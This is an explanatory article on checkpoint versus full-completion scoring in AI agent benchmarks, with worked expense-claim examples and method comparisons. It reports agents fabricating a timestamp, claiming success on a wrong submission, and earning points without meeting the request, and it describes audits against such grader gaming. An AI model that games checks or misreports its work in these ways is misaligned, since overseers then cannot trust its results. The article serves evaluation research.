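# Checkpoint scoring for AI agents that work across several applications, and how it differs from full task completion

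## What checkpoint scoring is and why it was introduced

Checkpoint scoring grades AI agents on long tasks by checking several separate conditions, each representing part of the task, and giving credit for each one met. End-to-end scoring instead gives credit only if the agent completes the whole task. Several recent benchmarks report both scores, which can differ widely on long tasks.

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software. The model reads a screen, a file or a message, picks an action such as a click or a command, checks the result and picks another, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the software around the model an "agent harness". Any test of an agent measures the harness and the model together.

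Much ordinary office work consists of multi-app workflows, which are tasks that need information or actions from two or more applications or services to reach one goal. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) presents a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, about two thirds of which need at least two applications. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim in an old reimbursement portal, using receipts from an email account, charges from a bank account, and the employee's details from an earlier report. A new email can arrive halfway through that requires the agent to revise the claim.

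A smaller version of that claim makes the terms concrete. Suppose a grader awards one point for each of six checkpoints:

1. The agent found the receipt in the email account.
2. The agent matched the receipt to a card charge in the bank account.
3. The claim form holds the correct amount.
4. The claim has the receipt as an attachment.
5. The portal lists the claim among its submissions.
6. The manager has a chat message about the claim.

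While the agent is filling in the form, a second email arrives with the corrected amount. The agent doesn't check the inbox again, so it submits the claim with the old amount and tells the manager it has done so. It passes five of the six checkpoints even though the claim is wrong.

A checkpoint is a stated condition that the grader checks separately and counts as part of the task done. The first two in the list are action-history checks. Looking up a receipt or a bank charge changes nothing in either account, so the grader has to look for evidence in the trajectory, the full record of what the agent saw, what it did and what the environment returned. The other four are final-state checks on the files, records and messages that exist when the run ends. The partial score combines the checkpoints the run passed into a number between 0 and 1, here 5/6, or about 0.83. Full completion requires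 every condition to hold at the end, so here it is 0. An agent that made this mistake on a hundred claims would have an average partial score of about 0.83 and a completion rate (the share of tasks fully completed) of zero.

Neither figure relies on the agent's own account of the run. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by telling the user the flight is booked, when the outcome that matters is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. Likewise, the message to the manager in the expense run is weak evidence that the agent completed the task.

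### What benchmark builders wanted from it

In early 2024 most language models failed nearly all of the harder agent tasks, so their success rates were near zero and gave researchers little to compare. *AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2024) gave this as one reason for a finer measure. It assembled 1,013 test environments, ranging from text-based household chores to web browsing, supplied subgoals for them, and reported a "progress rate" beside the usual success rate.

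Models have improved enormously since then, but the tasks have also become harder, and success rates of zero still occur. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) includes a test in which the agent has to find a target and sit down. Gemini 4 Argon found the target in seven of eight episodes, and in seven it came within 20 centimetres and made a sitting action. Fable found the target in none. Both had a success rate of zero. The intermediate results clearly separate the two models, but they also show that getting close to the target achieved little on its own, since the difficulty seems to lie in the last 20 centimetres.

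Ma and colleagues also objected that a success rate counts a nearly complete run and a barely started one as equal failures. Two years later, *OSWORLD 2.0* makes the same objection for much longer tasks. It argues that pass/fail scoring works for short tasks but is "too coarse" for long ones, because an agent that gets nowhere receives the same score as one that does most of the subtasks and skips a final verification. In the expense example, an agent that never opened the inbox would score the same as one that got everything right except the amount. A developer choosing which of the two to keep working on would want to know the difference. Five out of six may not be a near miss, though, because the count weights all six conditions equally and the one that failed determines how much money the employee gets.

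The third motive is debugging. *AgentQuest* (Gioacchini, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024) argues that a developer cannot tell from a success rate alone whether the agent fails completely or partly, whether it always fails at the same step, or whether more time would help. The paper therefore breaks each solution into "milestones", states that the agent has to reach on the way to the goal. Full completion is the special case with one milestone, the goal itself.

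They tried this on a GPT-4 agent with 15 instances of each of four tasks. In Mastermind, a code-guessing game, the agent reached about 55% of the milestones in 22 steps and then stalled because it kept repeating earlier guesses. After they changed the agent to deal with the repetition, its success rate rose from 0.47 to 0.60. On household tasks, the progress curve suggested that the agent was running out of steps, and doubling the limit from 60 to 120 raised its success rate from 0.86 to 0.93. The agent solved no Sudoku puzzles, and its average progress on them was 0.08. The two improvements amount to two more games of Mastermind and one more household task, so they are weak evidence that checkpoint scores lead to better agents. The diagnoses are more convincing, because the agent fell short on the three tasks for three different reasons, which a developer could not have identified from the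 success rates alone.

### Where the idea came from

The term "checkpoint" came to agent testing partly from software engineering. For *Mobile-Bench*, a benchmark of phone tasks, Deng, Xu and colleagues (2024) took it from automated software testing, where checkpoint coverage measures whether a program ran through the specified units in the specified order. This coverage does not measure whether the program's output was correct.

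"Checkpoint" also has an older, unrelated technical meaning, which causes some confusion. In *Analytic Models of Checkpointing for Concurrent Component-Based Software Systems*, Bajunaid and Menascé study checkpointing as a way to make software reliable, in which a system periodically saves its state so that it can return to the last save after a failure. Deng and colleagues cite Bajunaid and Menascé for their metric, but a checkpoint in an agent benchmark is only a condition to check and does not save or restore anything.

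Scoring parts of a task is older than language-model agents. DARPA (2013), the US defence research agency, ran a robotics contest with eight disaster-response tasks, including climbing a ladder, clearing debris and closing leaking valves, and scored teams out of 32 points. If the tasks counted equally, each was worth four points. The winning team got 27, which is not a multiple of four, so judges were presumably giving partial credit within tasks.

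Household benchmarks made the method explicit. *ALFRED* (2019) tests simulated robots on instructions such as putting a hot potato slice on the counter. That task has four goal conditions: a potato is sliced, a slice is hot, a slice is on the counter, and the same slice is both hot and on the counter. A robot that slices the potato and puts a cold slice on the counter meets two of the four conditions and scores 50%, but it gets zero for task success, which requires all four. *BEHAVIOR* (2021), another household benchmark, made the fraction of satisfied goal conditions its primary metric so that researchers could compare partial solutions.

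The claim by Ma and colleagues that their benchmark was the first to propose a fine-grained progress rate holds at most for language-model agents. Their benchmark also reused household tasks from AlfWorld, a text environment. In 2024, this kind of score spread to games, websites, phones and office software, where no simulator supplies a ready-made list of object positions to compare with the goal.

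The benchmarks of that year differed in what they took a checkpoint to be:

- Deng and colleagues checked the agent's action history. For a request about flights from Beijing to Shanghai, one checkpoint passes if the agent used a particular map application and either of two travel applications. An agent could collect that credit without recommending a flight, and they acknowledge that such a process measure makes the quality of the final outcome hard to assess.
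- Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *TOOLSANDBOX*, wanted signals from the middle of a run as well as the end, without forcing every agent down one route. They wrote milestones, events that must happen, and "minefields", events that must not. If a user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off, turning the service on is a milestone.
- Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *The Agent Company*, built an imitation software company with a code repository, a shared drive, a project tracker and a chat system, and wrote 175 tasks for it. Their checkpoints carry points according to their importance to the task, and can concern actions, the accuracy of data, or dealings with simulated colleagues. Finishing the whole task earns a large bonus on top.

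By 2026, tasks had become much longer. The median task in *OSWORLD 2.0* takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task. Each task has an average of 27.25 checkpoints, compared with 2.55 goal conditions in *ALFRED*. The grader checks the computer's final state against all the checkpoints and ignores the order of the agent's actions.

### The case for a single verdict

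An expense claim submitted with the wrong amount may well be worse than no claim, because someone now has to notice the error and withdraw it, and the chat message gives the manager no reason to check. A score of 0.83 does not reflect this, which becomes a problem if a team uses partial scores to decide whether a task passes. Anthropic lists requiring the combined score to reach a threshold as one way to score a task, and with a threshold of 0.8 the incorrect claim would pass.

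A single verdict is also harder to inflate. To earn it, an agent has to pass every check on the task, legitimately or not, whereas any one weak check can add to a partial score. Some old results from *ALFRED* illustrate this. In test rooms of the kind used for training, the strongest model completed 4.0% of tasks and met 9.4% of goal conditions. Another model, which received no instructions, completed 0.2% of tasks and met 5.0% of goal conditions, because it handled familiar objects in the ways it had learned in training. It had a twentieth of the stronger model's task success but more than half of its partial credit. Both models were very weak by present standards, and a capable agent would leave a much larger gap. Even so, an agent can still meet some conditions through habit or luck, but it will rarely meet all of them at once that way.

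Full completion scoring can also be inaccurate. If the checks are too loose, it passes runs that should fail. *OSWORLD 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route, with a grader that checks only the waypoints and would therefore accept a driving route. If the checks are too strict, a single one that rejects a harmless formatting difference turns a correct run into a failure. Suppose a task has 27 checkpoints and each one independently has a 1% chance of wrongly failing a correct run. About 24% of correct runs would then count as failures, while the average partial score across all correct runs would fall by only one percentage point. *OSWORLD 2.0* describes an audit of its tasks for errors in both directions, which seems the right response, since each added checkpoint is another chance for a faulty check to fail a correct run.

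Partial scores are also harder to interpret when averaged across tasks. *ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark of formal argument, awards partial credit by different rules on different tasks, so half marks on one task are not equivalent to half marks on another. It therefore compares partial scores only within a task, and averages only complete success across the benchmark. The same caution applies to office work, where one task's checkpoints may mostly test whether the agent opened the right files, and another's whether it got the figures right.

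A partial score can rank two runs in the wrong order. In *γ-Scape* (2026), a benchmark for simulated mobile robots, this can happen because an agent keeps its credit for an intermediate result after a later action has undone it. An agent that finds a valid alternative route can also succeed while covering fewer of the expected intermediate points. Complete-task success remains the benchmark's primary outcome.

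Most of these benchmarks report both numbers and give priority to full completion. *OSWORLD 2.0* criticizes full completion as coarse but still uses it as the primary metric. *Mind2Act World* (2026), a robotics benchmark, points out that a success rate hides how far a failed run got, while a progress score can reward work that never finishes the task. Its task score runs from 0 to 100 and reaches 100 exactly when the run succeeds, so partial credit cannot make up for an unmet final requirement. Under that rule, the expense agent could still score 83, but the claim would count as a failure.

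## How a run is matched against checkpoints

Besides a list of checkpoints, a grader needs a way to decide whether an agent has met each one. "The agent matched the receipt to a card charge" could mean that the agent opened the bank account, that it brought up the right transaction, or that the right figure ended up in the claim form. A grader that checks for a visit to the bank account can therefore reach a different verdict on the same run from one that checks the form.

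Checks differ mainly in what the grader reads. An action-history check can detect whether the agent looked something up, but it works only if the check's author anticipated how the agent would do the task. A final-state check gives the same result whatever steps the agent took, so it can't show whether the agent looked up a correct answer or guessed it. Some benchmarks use only one kind of check. Others compare the environment with the goal repeatedly during the run, which falls between the two.

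### Searching the action history

The grader that Deng and colleagues built for phone tasks searches a log of the agent's actions for particular strings. Their agents can tap, type and scroll, or they can send a command directly to an application through its programming interface (API), and the log records both. There are three types of checkpoint:

- A package checkpoint is the unique identifier of an application, and shows whether the agent used the right one.
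- A key-phrase checkpoint is a phrase from the user's request, which stands for a step the agent has to carry out on the screen.
- An API checkpoint is a command the agent has to issue.

Key phrases make up about half of all the checkpoints. Three formulas turn the matches into scores. For a list of strings, the "sequential" score is

$$\text{sequential score} = \frac{\text{number of listed strings that appear in the action history}}{\text{number of listed strings}}$$

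The "conjunctive" score is 1 if every string in a set appears in the history and 0 otherwise. The "disjunctive" score is 1 if at least one appears, which allows for language models' tendency to vary their wording. The "sequential" formula, as published, measures only how much of the list appears in the history and, despite its name, ignores order.

Deng and colleagues report results at two levels. Level 1 covers only the package checkpoints, so it shows whether the agent chose the right applications. Level 2 adds the key phrases and API commands, and is meant to show whether the agent followed the path the researchers laid down.

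In one flight-booking test case, the user wants to leave next Friday. The package checkpoint requires the map application Amap and a travel application, either Ctrip or Qunar. The key phrases are "flight", "Beijing", "Shanghai" and "next Friday". The two API commands open Amap and make it plan a route to Shanghai.

Suppose an agent opens Amap with the first command, switches to Ctrip and searches for flights from Beijing to Shanghai, but forgets the date. The package checkpoint passes, so the level 1 score is perfect. Three of the four key phrases appear, for a score of 0.75, and one of the two commands is missing. A developer who looks at the separate checks can see that the agent dropped the date.

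Suppose the agent goes straight to Ctrip and finds a good flight on the right day. The package checkpoint fails completely because the conjunctive rule also requires Amap, and both API commands are missing too. Yet the user has what they asked for, and a map seems to add little to booking a flight. The method can accept alternative routes, as the "Ctrip or Qunar" clause shows, but only those the author thought to include.

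The matching can also give an agent too much credit. An agent that searches for flights from Shanghai to Beijing produces all four key phrases and gets full marks for them. An agent that picks the correct date from a calendar without typing "next Friday" may instead lose credit for a phrase. Deng and colleagues have GPT-4 judge separately whether the agent finished the task, rather than relying on these matches.

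### Keeping the best state so far

Ma and colleagues compare the environment with the goal after every step. A function $f$ gives a number between 0 and 1 for how closely a state $s$ matches the goal $g$, and the progress rate at step $t$ is the best match up to that point:

$$r_t = \max_{0 \le i \le t} f(s_i, g)$$

For spreadsheet tasks, $f$ is the share of cells whose values match those in the same positions of a finished reference sheet. In one task, the agent must calculate the profit on each product and then sort the table by profit. When GPT-4 filled in one more cell, its progress rate rose from 0.47 to 0.49. Because cells are compared by position, the rate can greatly understate how much work the agent has done. An agent that has calculated every profit correctly but has not yet sorted the table gets credit only for the cells that already happen to be in the right place.

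Many tasks have no such natural measure of closeness. An agent holding an egg is not a measurable distance from having a clean egg in the microwave. For these tasks Ma and colleagues split the goal into $K$ subgoals, and the match for each one is either 0 or 1:

$$r_t = \max_{i \le t} \; \frac{\text{number of subgoals that state } s_i \text{ matches}}{K}$$

The egg task has four subgoals: open the fridge, take the egg, clean it at the sink and put it in the microwave. The household environment describes everything in text, so the grader searches its replies for a pattern, such as "You pick up the pencil" followed by the pencil's number. When GPT-4 opened the fridge, its progress rate rose from 0 to 0.25.

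Read literally, the subgoal formula scores a run by its best single state. But a reply confirming that the egg is in the microwave does not show that the agent opened the fridge earlier, so a finished run could score as little as 0.25. The published examples fit a different rule, in which a subgoal stays met once the agent has met it. In a text adventure, GPT-4's rate rose from 0.43 to 0.57 when it took a shower. This looks like a step from three sevenths to four sevenths, although later states of the game may not show that the agent showered.

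The two readings give different scores when an agent undoes one result to get another. If a task has two subgoals, and the agent meets one, reverses it and then meets the other, its best single state is worth 0.5 but its accumulated credit is 1. The rate never falls under either reading, so the agent keeps credit for work it has since undone.

This kind of scoring also requires a unique sequence of subgoals for each task. Ma and colleagues explain why with a simulated science school in which a tool such as a thermometer may be in several rooms. The same state can be far along one route to the goal and near the start of another, so it has no single progress rate.

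They solved this by editing the tasks. For example, they expanded an instruction to freeze orange juice to specify the kitchen, list the objects to use (a metal pot, a freezer, a thermometer and a fridge) and include a reminder to monitor the temperature. For tasks that query a database, they designed the tools so that no action could substitute for another. They also give no credit for a correct answer that the model produces without consulting the database.

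An agent can still take detours, and Ma and colleagues had to edit only 5% of their problems. But the edits leave the agent less to work out, because they specify which room and which tools to use. Office tasks would probably need many more edits, because the same figure is often available in an email, a spreadsheet and a bank record.

### Milestones in a partial order

The milestone graph of Lu and colleagues lets the author fix the order of events where it matters and leave it open where it doesn't. The graph for their text-message example, in which the phone's cellular service is off, has four milestones:

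1. The settings database shows that cellular service is on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the correct arguments, before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent calls the send-message tool with the correct arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains a message with exactly the right phone number and roughly the right text, after milestone 3.

The grader checks the contact search and the send-message call against the action history, and the other two milestones against the state of the phone. It handles all four in the same way.

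After each turn of the conversation, the environment saves a snapshot of its databases, including a log of the tool calls. The grader compares each milestone with each snapshot and gives the pair a similarity between 0 and 1. The comparison depends on the field. The cellular setting has to match exactly, while the grader scores the message text by how much its wording overlaps with the expected text. If a record has several fields, the grader takes the geometric mean of their similarities, so a zero in any field makes the record's similarity zero.

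The grader then looks for the best way to assign the $m$ milestones to snapshots:

$$\text{score}_{+} = \max_{f} \; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{sim}\big(v_i, f(v_i)\big)$$

Here $v_i$ is a milestone and $f(v_i)$ is the snapshot assigned to it. The maximum covers only assignments that follow the order of the arrows in the graph.

In the example run, the agent finds the contact, tries to send the message, gets a connection error, turns on cellular service and tries again. The log now contains two calls to the send-message tool. The first call came before the service was on, so it cannot count as milestone 3, and the search matches milestone 3 to the second call. Whoever wrote the milestones did not have to predict how many attempts the agent would need.

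Suppose that the first three milestones match fully, the phone number is right and the text has an overlap of 0.64 with the expected wording. The message record gets $\sqrt{1 \times 0.64} = 0.8$, and the run scores $(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.8)/4 = 0.95$. If one digit of the phone number is wrong, the message record gets $\sqrt{0 \times 0.64} = 0$. The send-message call also has an incorrect argument, so milestone 3 should fail too, and the score falls to 0.5. The larger penalty for a wrong number seems about right, because the text would go to a stranger, while a slightly reworded text would still do its job.

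Checks can also link milestones to each other. One type traces information between tools by requiring the output of an earlier tool call to appear in a later one. Another can catch side effects by confirming that a given database did not change between two milestones.

The grader scores minefields, the events that must not happen, in the same way as milestones. This gives $\text{score}_{-}$, and the grader then combines the two:

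$$\text{score} = \text{score}_{+} \times \mathbb{1}\big[\text{score}_{-} = 0\big]$$

The last term is 1 if the run has no similarity to the minefields and 0 otherwise. In one test, the agent needs the current time but has no tool that provides it. GPT-4 made up a timestamp and passed it to a tool that calculates time differences, and the run scored zero because that call was a minefield.

An agent can avoid every minefield by doing very little. A small Mistral model averaged 76.8 out of 100 on tasks with information missing, while GPT-4o averaged only 42.0. But on tasks that needed several tool calls, the Mistral model averaged 9.5 and GPT-4o 80.1. Lu and colleagues attribute the weaker models' high scores to their failure to call tools at all, which is surely correct. A minefield score is therefore informative only for agents that also do well on tasks they can complete.

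A run can match a milestone graph even if it includes repeated attempts or extra steps, and it can reach the milestones in any order that the arrows allow. The matches also show how far a failed run got. In one case, GPT-4o ran out of turns before the last milestone, but the earlier matches showed that it could change the phone's settings and request its location. Lu and colleagues therefore concluded that the model needed to resolve such settings in fewer turns.

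A run loses credit if it skips a milestone, even if the final result is correct. For example, an agent that finds the phone number in an old message instead of searching the contacts can send exactly the right text and still score only 0.75, because no snapshot shows a contact search, whatever order the snapshots are in.

### Writing the alternatives into the graph

One response is to list the alternative routes in advance, as *PSPA-BENCH* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does for phone tasks that depend on the user's preferences. Each task has a graph of small steps, with arrows showing which steps depend on others, and any path from start to end is a valid way to do the task. To find a restaurant, for example, the agent can either search by keyword or choose a type of restaurant and then set filters such as price and distance.

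A language model reads the trajectory and assigns each action to a step in the graph, or to no step. The grader then chooses the path with the most completed steps:

$$P^{*} = \arg\max_{P} \; \big(\text{number of steps on path } P \text{ that some action completes}\big)$$

If two paths tie, the scoring method chooses the one with more completed steps that depend on the user's preferences. If they still tie, it chooses the shorter path, and after that the one whose completed steps appear earliest in the run. The score is the share of steps on the chosen path that the agent completed.

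Nie and colleagues compared this score with people's ratings of how much of each task was complete, using 25 tasks all run with the same agent. The correlation was 0.95, compared with only 0.47 for a score that measured the same runs against one fixed path. The sample is small, and the tasks were built around personal preferences, where a fixed path should do worst, but the gap is large enough that it probably reflects a real advantage.

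The grader chooses the path with the most completed steps, not the highest share of completed steps, so a finished task can get less than full credit. Suppose a task has five common steps and a choice between a one-step branch and a four-step branch. An agent completes two steps of the long branch, abandons it, and finishes the task by the short one. It has completed all six steps of the short path but seven of the nine on the long path, so the grader chooses the long path and scores the run 0.78.

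The graph also leaves out any valid route that nobody thought of. Nie and colleagues compared their model judge with human annotators on 100 runs, and the two disagreed in about 7% of cases. Valid paths missing from the checklist accounted for 31% of those disagreements, or about 2% of all judgements. This is low, but the check covered everyday phone tasks such as shopping and navigation, which can be done in only a limited number of ways.

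Under the judge's instructions, a step counts as incomplete if a step it depends on is incomplete. An agent that gets past an early step by an unlisted route can therefore lose credit for everything that follows.

### Checking what is left at the end

*OSWORLD 2.0* does not use a list of routes, because its grader checks only the files and website records that exist after the agent stops. The benchmark hosts its own copies of services such as email and banking. These copies store their state as structured data, so a program can directly look up a value in a submitted claim.

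The benchmark uses a model judge for results that are hard for a program to check, such as whether an edited image meets the visual requirements or whether an email suits its context. The judge answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Model judges account for 11.53% of the total score and at most half of the score for any one task. On sample states from 20 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge in the main experiments, agreed with human annotators on 98.5% of checkpoints. At that rate, judging errors would barely change the average partial score, but a single error can still change whether a run counts as fully complete.

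In the benchmark's expense task, the user wants to claim the costs of a conference and a talk at Stanford. One run took 493 steps across five applications and submitted a report, but scored 0.76. It lost credit for errors in the location given for the daily allowance and for leaving some images out of the attachments.

The form needs an employee number that is available only in an earlier expense report, so a correct number is good evidence that the agent looked it up. At step 249, the agent also checked the receipts against the card charges in the bank account, as the user suggested, but the amounts in the form would have been the same if it had skipped the bank and copied them from the receipts. A final-state check provides evidence of a lookup only if the lookup supplies something that ends up in the result. A task author who wants evidence of the bank check could ask for the transaction's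 reference number on the form.

Taking an unforeseen route usually doesn't lower the agent's score here. Agents completed one task both by working through the screen and by editing the underlying data directly. In another, which uses Chrome's dinosaur game, GPT-5.5 reached a passing score with a script that read the pixels and generated the key presses. The final state contains a passing score whether the agent plays the game itself or uses a script. The benchmark's analysis labels this run "untested" for the skill the task was meant to measure, which is reacting to a moving screen.

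Final-state checks can still penalise an unexpected route if it leaves a different kind of result. In a task based on a slide-animation tutorial, GPT-5.5 lost credit because it produced a series of rendered images and the grader checked for editable objects. A run can also lose points when the grader fails to recognise an equivalent form of a correct answer. This happened in a visa application task, where Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that a bank certificate showed $12,000 when the programme required $18,000, asked the user for a new one, checked it and submitted the application.

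### The expense claim under each method

The methods can be compared on two runs of the smaller expense claim, which has six checkpoints. In the first run, the agent misses the second email and submits the old amount. In the second, the agent submits a correct claim but confirms the card charge from a statement in the inbox instead of opening the bank account. Whoever wrote the checkpoints expected the agent to open the bank account and did not think of the emailed statement.

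Applying each set of rules to these invented runs gives the following scores:

| Method | Rules from | Claim with the old amount | Correct claim, charge confirmed from an emailed statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action history | Deng and colleagues | applications 1, key phrases 1 | applications 0, key phrases 1 |
| Best state so far | Ma and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Milestone graph | Lu and colleagues | 0.83, 0.67 or 0 | 0.83 |
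| Graph with alternative paths | Nie and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Final state | *OSWORLD 2.0* | 0.75 | 1 |

For the action-history scores, suppose the user's request was "Claim back my Lisbon hotel and tell Dana when it's done", and the package checkpoint requires the email, bank, portal and chat applications. The key phrases come from the request, which does not mention an amount, so matching them cannot reveal a wrong amount. The incorrect claim gets full marks. The correct claim fails the package checkpoint because the agent did not open the bank application.

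Under best-state scoring, each run misses one of six subgoals, so the runs tie. Ma and colleagues would presumably have avoided the tie by telling the agent to use the bank account, which would rule out using the emailed statement.

Under the milestone graph, the incorrect claim can receive three different scores, depending on how the author defined the graph. If the submission milestone requires only that a claim exists, the run misses one milestone of six. If that milestone also specifies the amount, the zero for that field makes the whole record score zero, and the run misses two. If the author made submitting an outdated amount a minefield, the run scores zero.

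In the graph with alternative paths, the amount depends on the card charge, the submission depends on the amount and the attachment, and the chat message depends on the submission. The incorrect claim keeps credit for finding the receipt, matching the charge and attaching the receipt. The correct claim loses credit for the card charge and everything that depends on it, which leaves only the receipt and the attachment. If the author had listed the emailed statement as an alternative, the correct claim would have scored 1.

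The final-state grader cannot check whether the agent found the receipt or matched the charge, so it scores only four of the six checkpoints. The incorrect claim passes three of them and the correct claim passes all four. The only other method that ranks the correct claim higher is a milestone graph that either ties the submission to the amount or includes the minefield.

The employer may also care how the agent got the amount. If company policy requires a check against the bank's records, an agent that reads the emailed statement has made some attempt to comply, while one that copies the figure from the receipt has not. Both would score 1 on the final state, so they can be told apart only by their trajectories.

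## How checkpoints are written and tested

In the expense example, the agent that used the emailed statement lost credit because nobody had thought of that route when writing the checkpoints. Better matching rules would not have fixed this fault in the list. A list can also omit something the task needs, describe a requirement so loosely that wrong work passes, or divide the task so coarsely that a developer learns very little from a failed run.

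### Writing checkpoints by hand

The people who build a benchmark's tasks usually write its checkpoints too. A small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0*. They learned each line of work from video tutorials, official documentation and the software itself, then wrote the instructions, prepared the files and programmed the checks. A second annotator reviewed each draft for problems such as ambiguous grading criteria. The team also had a language model propose tasks but kept only a few, partly because the designs didn't account for other valid solutions.

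Ma and colleagues labelled their subgoals themselves and checked them in three rounds. To check a task, an inspector worked through it and watched how the score changed after each step. If a change looked unreasonable, more annotators discussed whether to revise the subgoals. In the second round, after the annotators had reviewed their own work, two people inspected a sample from each of the nine task types. They found errors in 25% of the sampled text adventures, 10% of the household tasks, 5% of the planning puzzles and 4.2% of the grid-world tasks, and none in the other five types. The team then corrected these errors and similar ones elsewhere. An error rate of 25% is high after a self-review, so the people who write subgoals probably shouldn't be the only ones to check them.

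Deng and colleagues tested their checkpoints by comparing them with lists that people had written. GPT-4 had written all the multi-app requests in their phone benchmark, and the checkpoints came from the generated data. They sampled 100 tasks of each type and counted the checkpoints that appeared in both lists:

| Task type | Generated | Written by people | In both | Share of generated | Share of human |
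|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One app, one task | 395 | 412 | 372 | 94% | 90% |
| One app, several tasks | 546 | 598 | 466 | 85% | 78% |
| Several apps | 513 | 623 | 412 | 80% | 66% |

Deng and colleagues report only the precision of the generated checkpoints, meaning the share that people would also have written. For multi-app tasks, it is 80%. Precision does not fall when the generator leaves out a checkpoint, so a generator that wrote a single obvious checkpoint for each task could score 100%.

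Dividing by the number of human checkpoints instead gives a recall of only 66%. The generated lists lacked 211 checkpoints that people had included, or about two per task, and contained 101 that people had not. A missing checkpoint can inflate a score because the agent can skip that step without penalty, while an unnecessary one can lower the score of a correct run. A benchmark with high precision but low recall may therefore look well made and still miss many of the agents' mistakes.

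The human lists are also an imperfect standard, because two people might divide the same task differently. The comparison includes no figure for how often they would agree. Some of the 211 missing checkpoints may be finer divisions of steps that the generated lists already covered.

Deng and colleagues trace most of the poor data to inaccurate descriptions of the applications and to vague requests. One vague request was for "pictures related to Beijing". A person would expect to use a search engine or a map, but a language model might reasonably spend the whole run searching the phone's photo gallery. No list of checkpoints can fairly score both readings, so the request has to change.

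### How finely to divide a task

*Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, a master's dissertation by Milsom (2025), adds a client database and 12 finance tasks to the simulated software company of Xu and colleagues. Milsom objects that the original tasks often had fewer than three checkpoints, each worth many points. When an agent failed one, a developer could not tell whether it had failed to open the files, miscalculated or saved the result in the wrong place. Some checks also gave credit for weak evidence, such as the existence of a file or a keyword in the trajectory.

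The new tasks have three to five checkpoints each. In one, the agent has to work out a client's net worth. It gets one point for opening the files of assets and liabilities, one for the correct totals, and two for saving a one-line file with the right figure in the required format. If the agent leaves no clear evidence of an early step, a correct final file can also earn the credit for that step.

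Some of the problems that Milsom identified remain despite the finer division. The 12 tasks have 42 checkpoints worth 49 points, so some checkpoints are still weighted heavily. In a task that requires adding up a client's assets, the correct total is worth three of the five points. GPT-4o scored one point on that task without opening any of the three source files. Every checkpoint except creating the output file requires those files or the correct total, so the point presumably came from creating that file. Milsom criticised the same kind of weak evidence.

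GPT-4o earned 8 of 54 points on the 12 original finance tasks and 24 of 49 on the new ones. Milsom attributes the rise to better checkpoints and says the new tasks are not easier. The comparison cannot show this because the tasks differ and the new environment kept local copies of some files that the agent might otherwise have failed to reach. A fair test would apply both styles of checkpoint to the same runs.

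Milsom also ran the new tasks with brief and detailed instructions. The agent earned 24 points with the brief instructions and 34 with the detailed ones, which specified things such as file locations, column names and calculation methods. Much of the gain came from the agent finding the right files, but the grader also checked some of these details. If a checkpoint tests for a particular column name, the instructions need to give that name, or the agent can lose credit for choosing a different but reasonable one.

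Adding checkpoints can help when a score would otherwise stay flat for most of a run. The original subgoals of one grid-world task gave credit only when the agent found or picked up an object, so Ma and colleagues rewrote them to also give credit for reaching another room. But if the expense claim had a checkpoint for opening each of its four applications, an agent could pass four checkpoints before doing any useful work. The reviewers of *OSWORLD 2.0* look for such "shallow intermediate states" and check that the weights are balanced. A sensible test for any checkpoint is whether passing it would help someone who took over the unfinished task.

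### Auditing the checks

Each task in *OSWORLD 2.0* goes through three stages of testing. First, a coding agent writes tests that run the expected solutions through the scoring rules. Two people then independently complete the task to confirm that the instructions are sufficient and that the checkpoints cover the main work. Finally, several frontier agents attempt the task, and their runs can reveal solutions that the annotator did not foresee. If the results disagree at any stage, the team revises the task. Tasks that remain ambiguous or infeasible are removed.

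One audit looks for ways to earn points without satisfying the request. Reviewers read the scoring rules and the agents' runs, and coding agents write tests that try to earn points this way, for example by changing data in the browser's storage. In the walking-route task, the waypoint check was accurate, but the list had no check on the mode of travel. Testing each check separately would not have revealed this problem, because someone had to compare the whole list with the user's request.

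In the other audit, the team looks for correct work that the grader didn't credit, often because of a harmless formatting difference. If the task has a limited range of valid answers, the team makes the check more tolerant or gives a model judge a narrow question to answer. Otherwise, the team tightens the instructions or drops the task. To avoid the same problem, Milsom's graders remove currency symbols and commas from input figures before recalculating the totals, and ignore row order unless the task specifies one.

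Fixing one kind of error can introduce the other. A check that ignored currency symbols in the expense form would accept both "€1,250" and "1250", but it would also accept a claim for £1,250. The audits miss some faults too. The visa application run described earlier lost points for giving a correct answer in an equivalent form, even though the benchmark had already been through all these stages.

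### Generating checkpoints from the task

In 2024, Ma and colleagues reported that language models could not yet write accurate subgoals for their tasks. Two methods from 2026 show how much this has changed.

Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, describe a method (GCPC) in which people write general rules once and a language model applies them to every task. They used it on SkillsBench, a benchmark that tests whether written procedures, called skills, help agents. The method has five steps:

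1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the task's instructions and the benchmark's own pass/fail tests, and writes a checklist. It doesn't see any agent's run or a model solution, so the checklist has less reason to favour one route.
2. Each item must include a word-for-word quotation from the instructions. A program rejects the item if the quotation isn't there, if the item refers to a test that doesn't exist, or if it merely repeats test code.
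3. The checklist is then frozen, which prevents anyone from adapting it to a particular run.
4. GPT-5.4-mini reads the log of a run and answers yes, no or "abstain" for each item. Only tool outputs and file contents count as evidence, so the agent can't earn credit by saying that it did something.
5. The score is the number of yes answers divided by the number of yes and no answers.

The resulting checklists contain 713 items for 87 tasks, with 4 to 15 items per task and a median of 8. The benchmark's existing tests cover 82.3% of the items. A program could check another 14.9%, but nobody has written it yet, and the remaining 2.8% require judgement.

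All 713 items passed the validator, but this is weak evidence of their quality because Qin and colleagues reviewed and regenerated any that failed. The quotation rule makes it hard for the model to invent a requirement, so it should improve precision. It does not improve recall, because a checklist can quote the instructions accurately and still omit half of the requirements. The validator does not compare the items with a complete list written by people.

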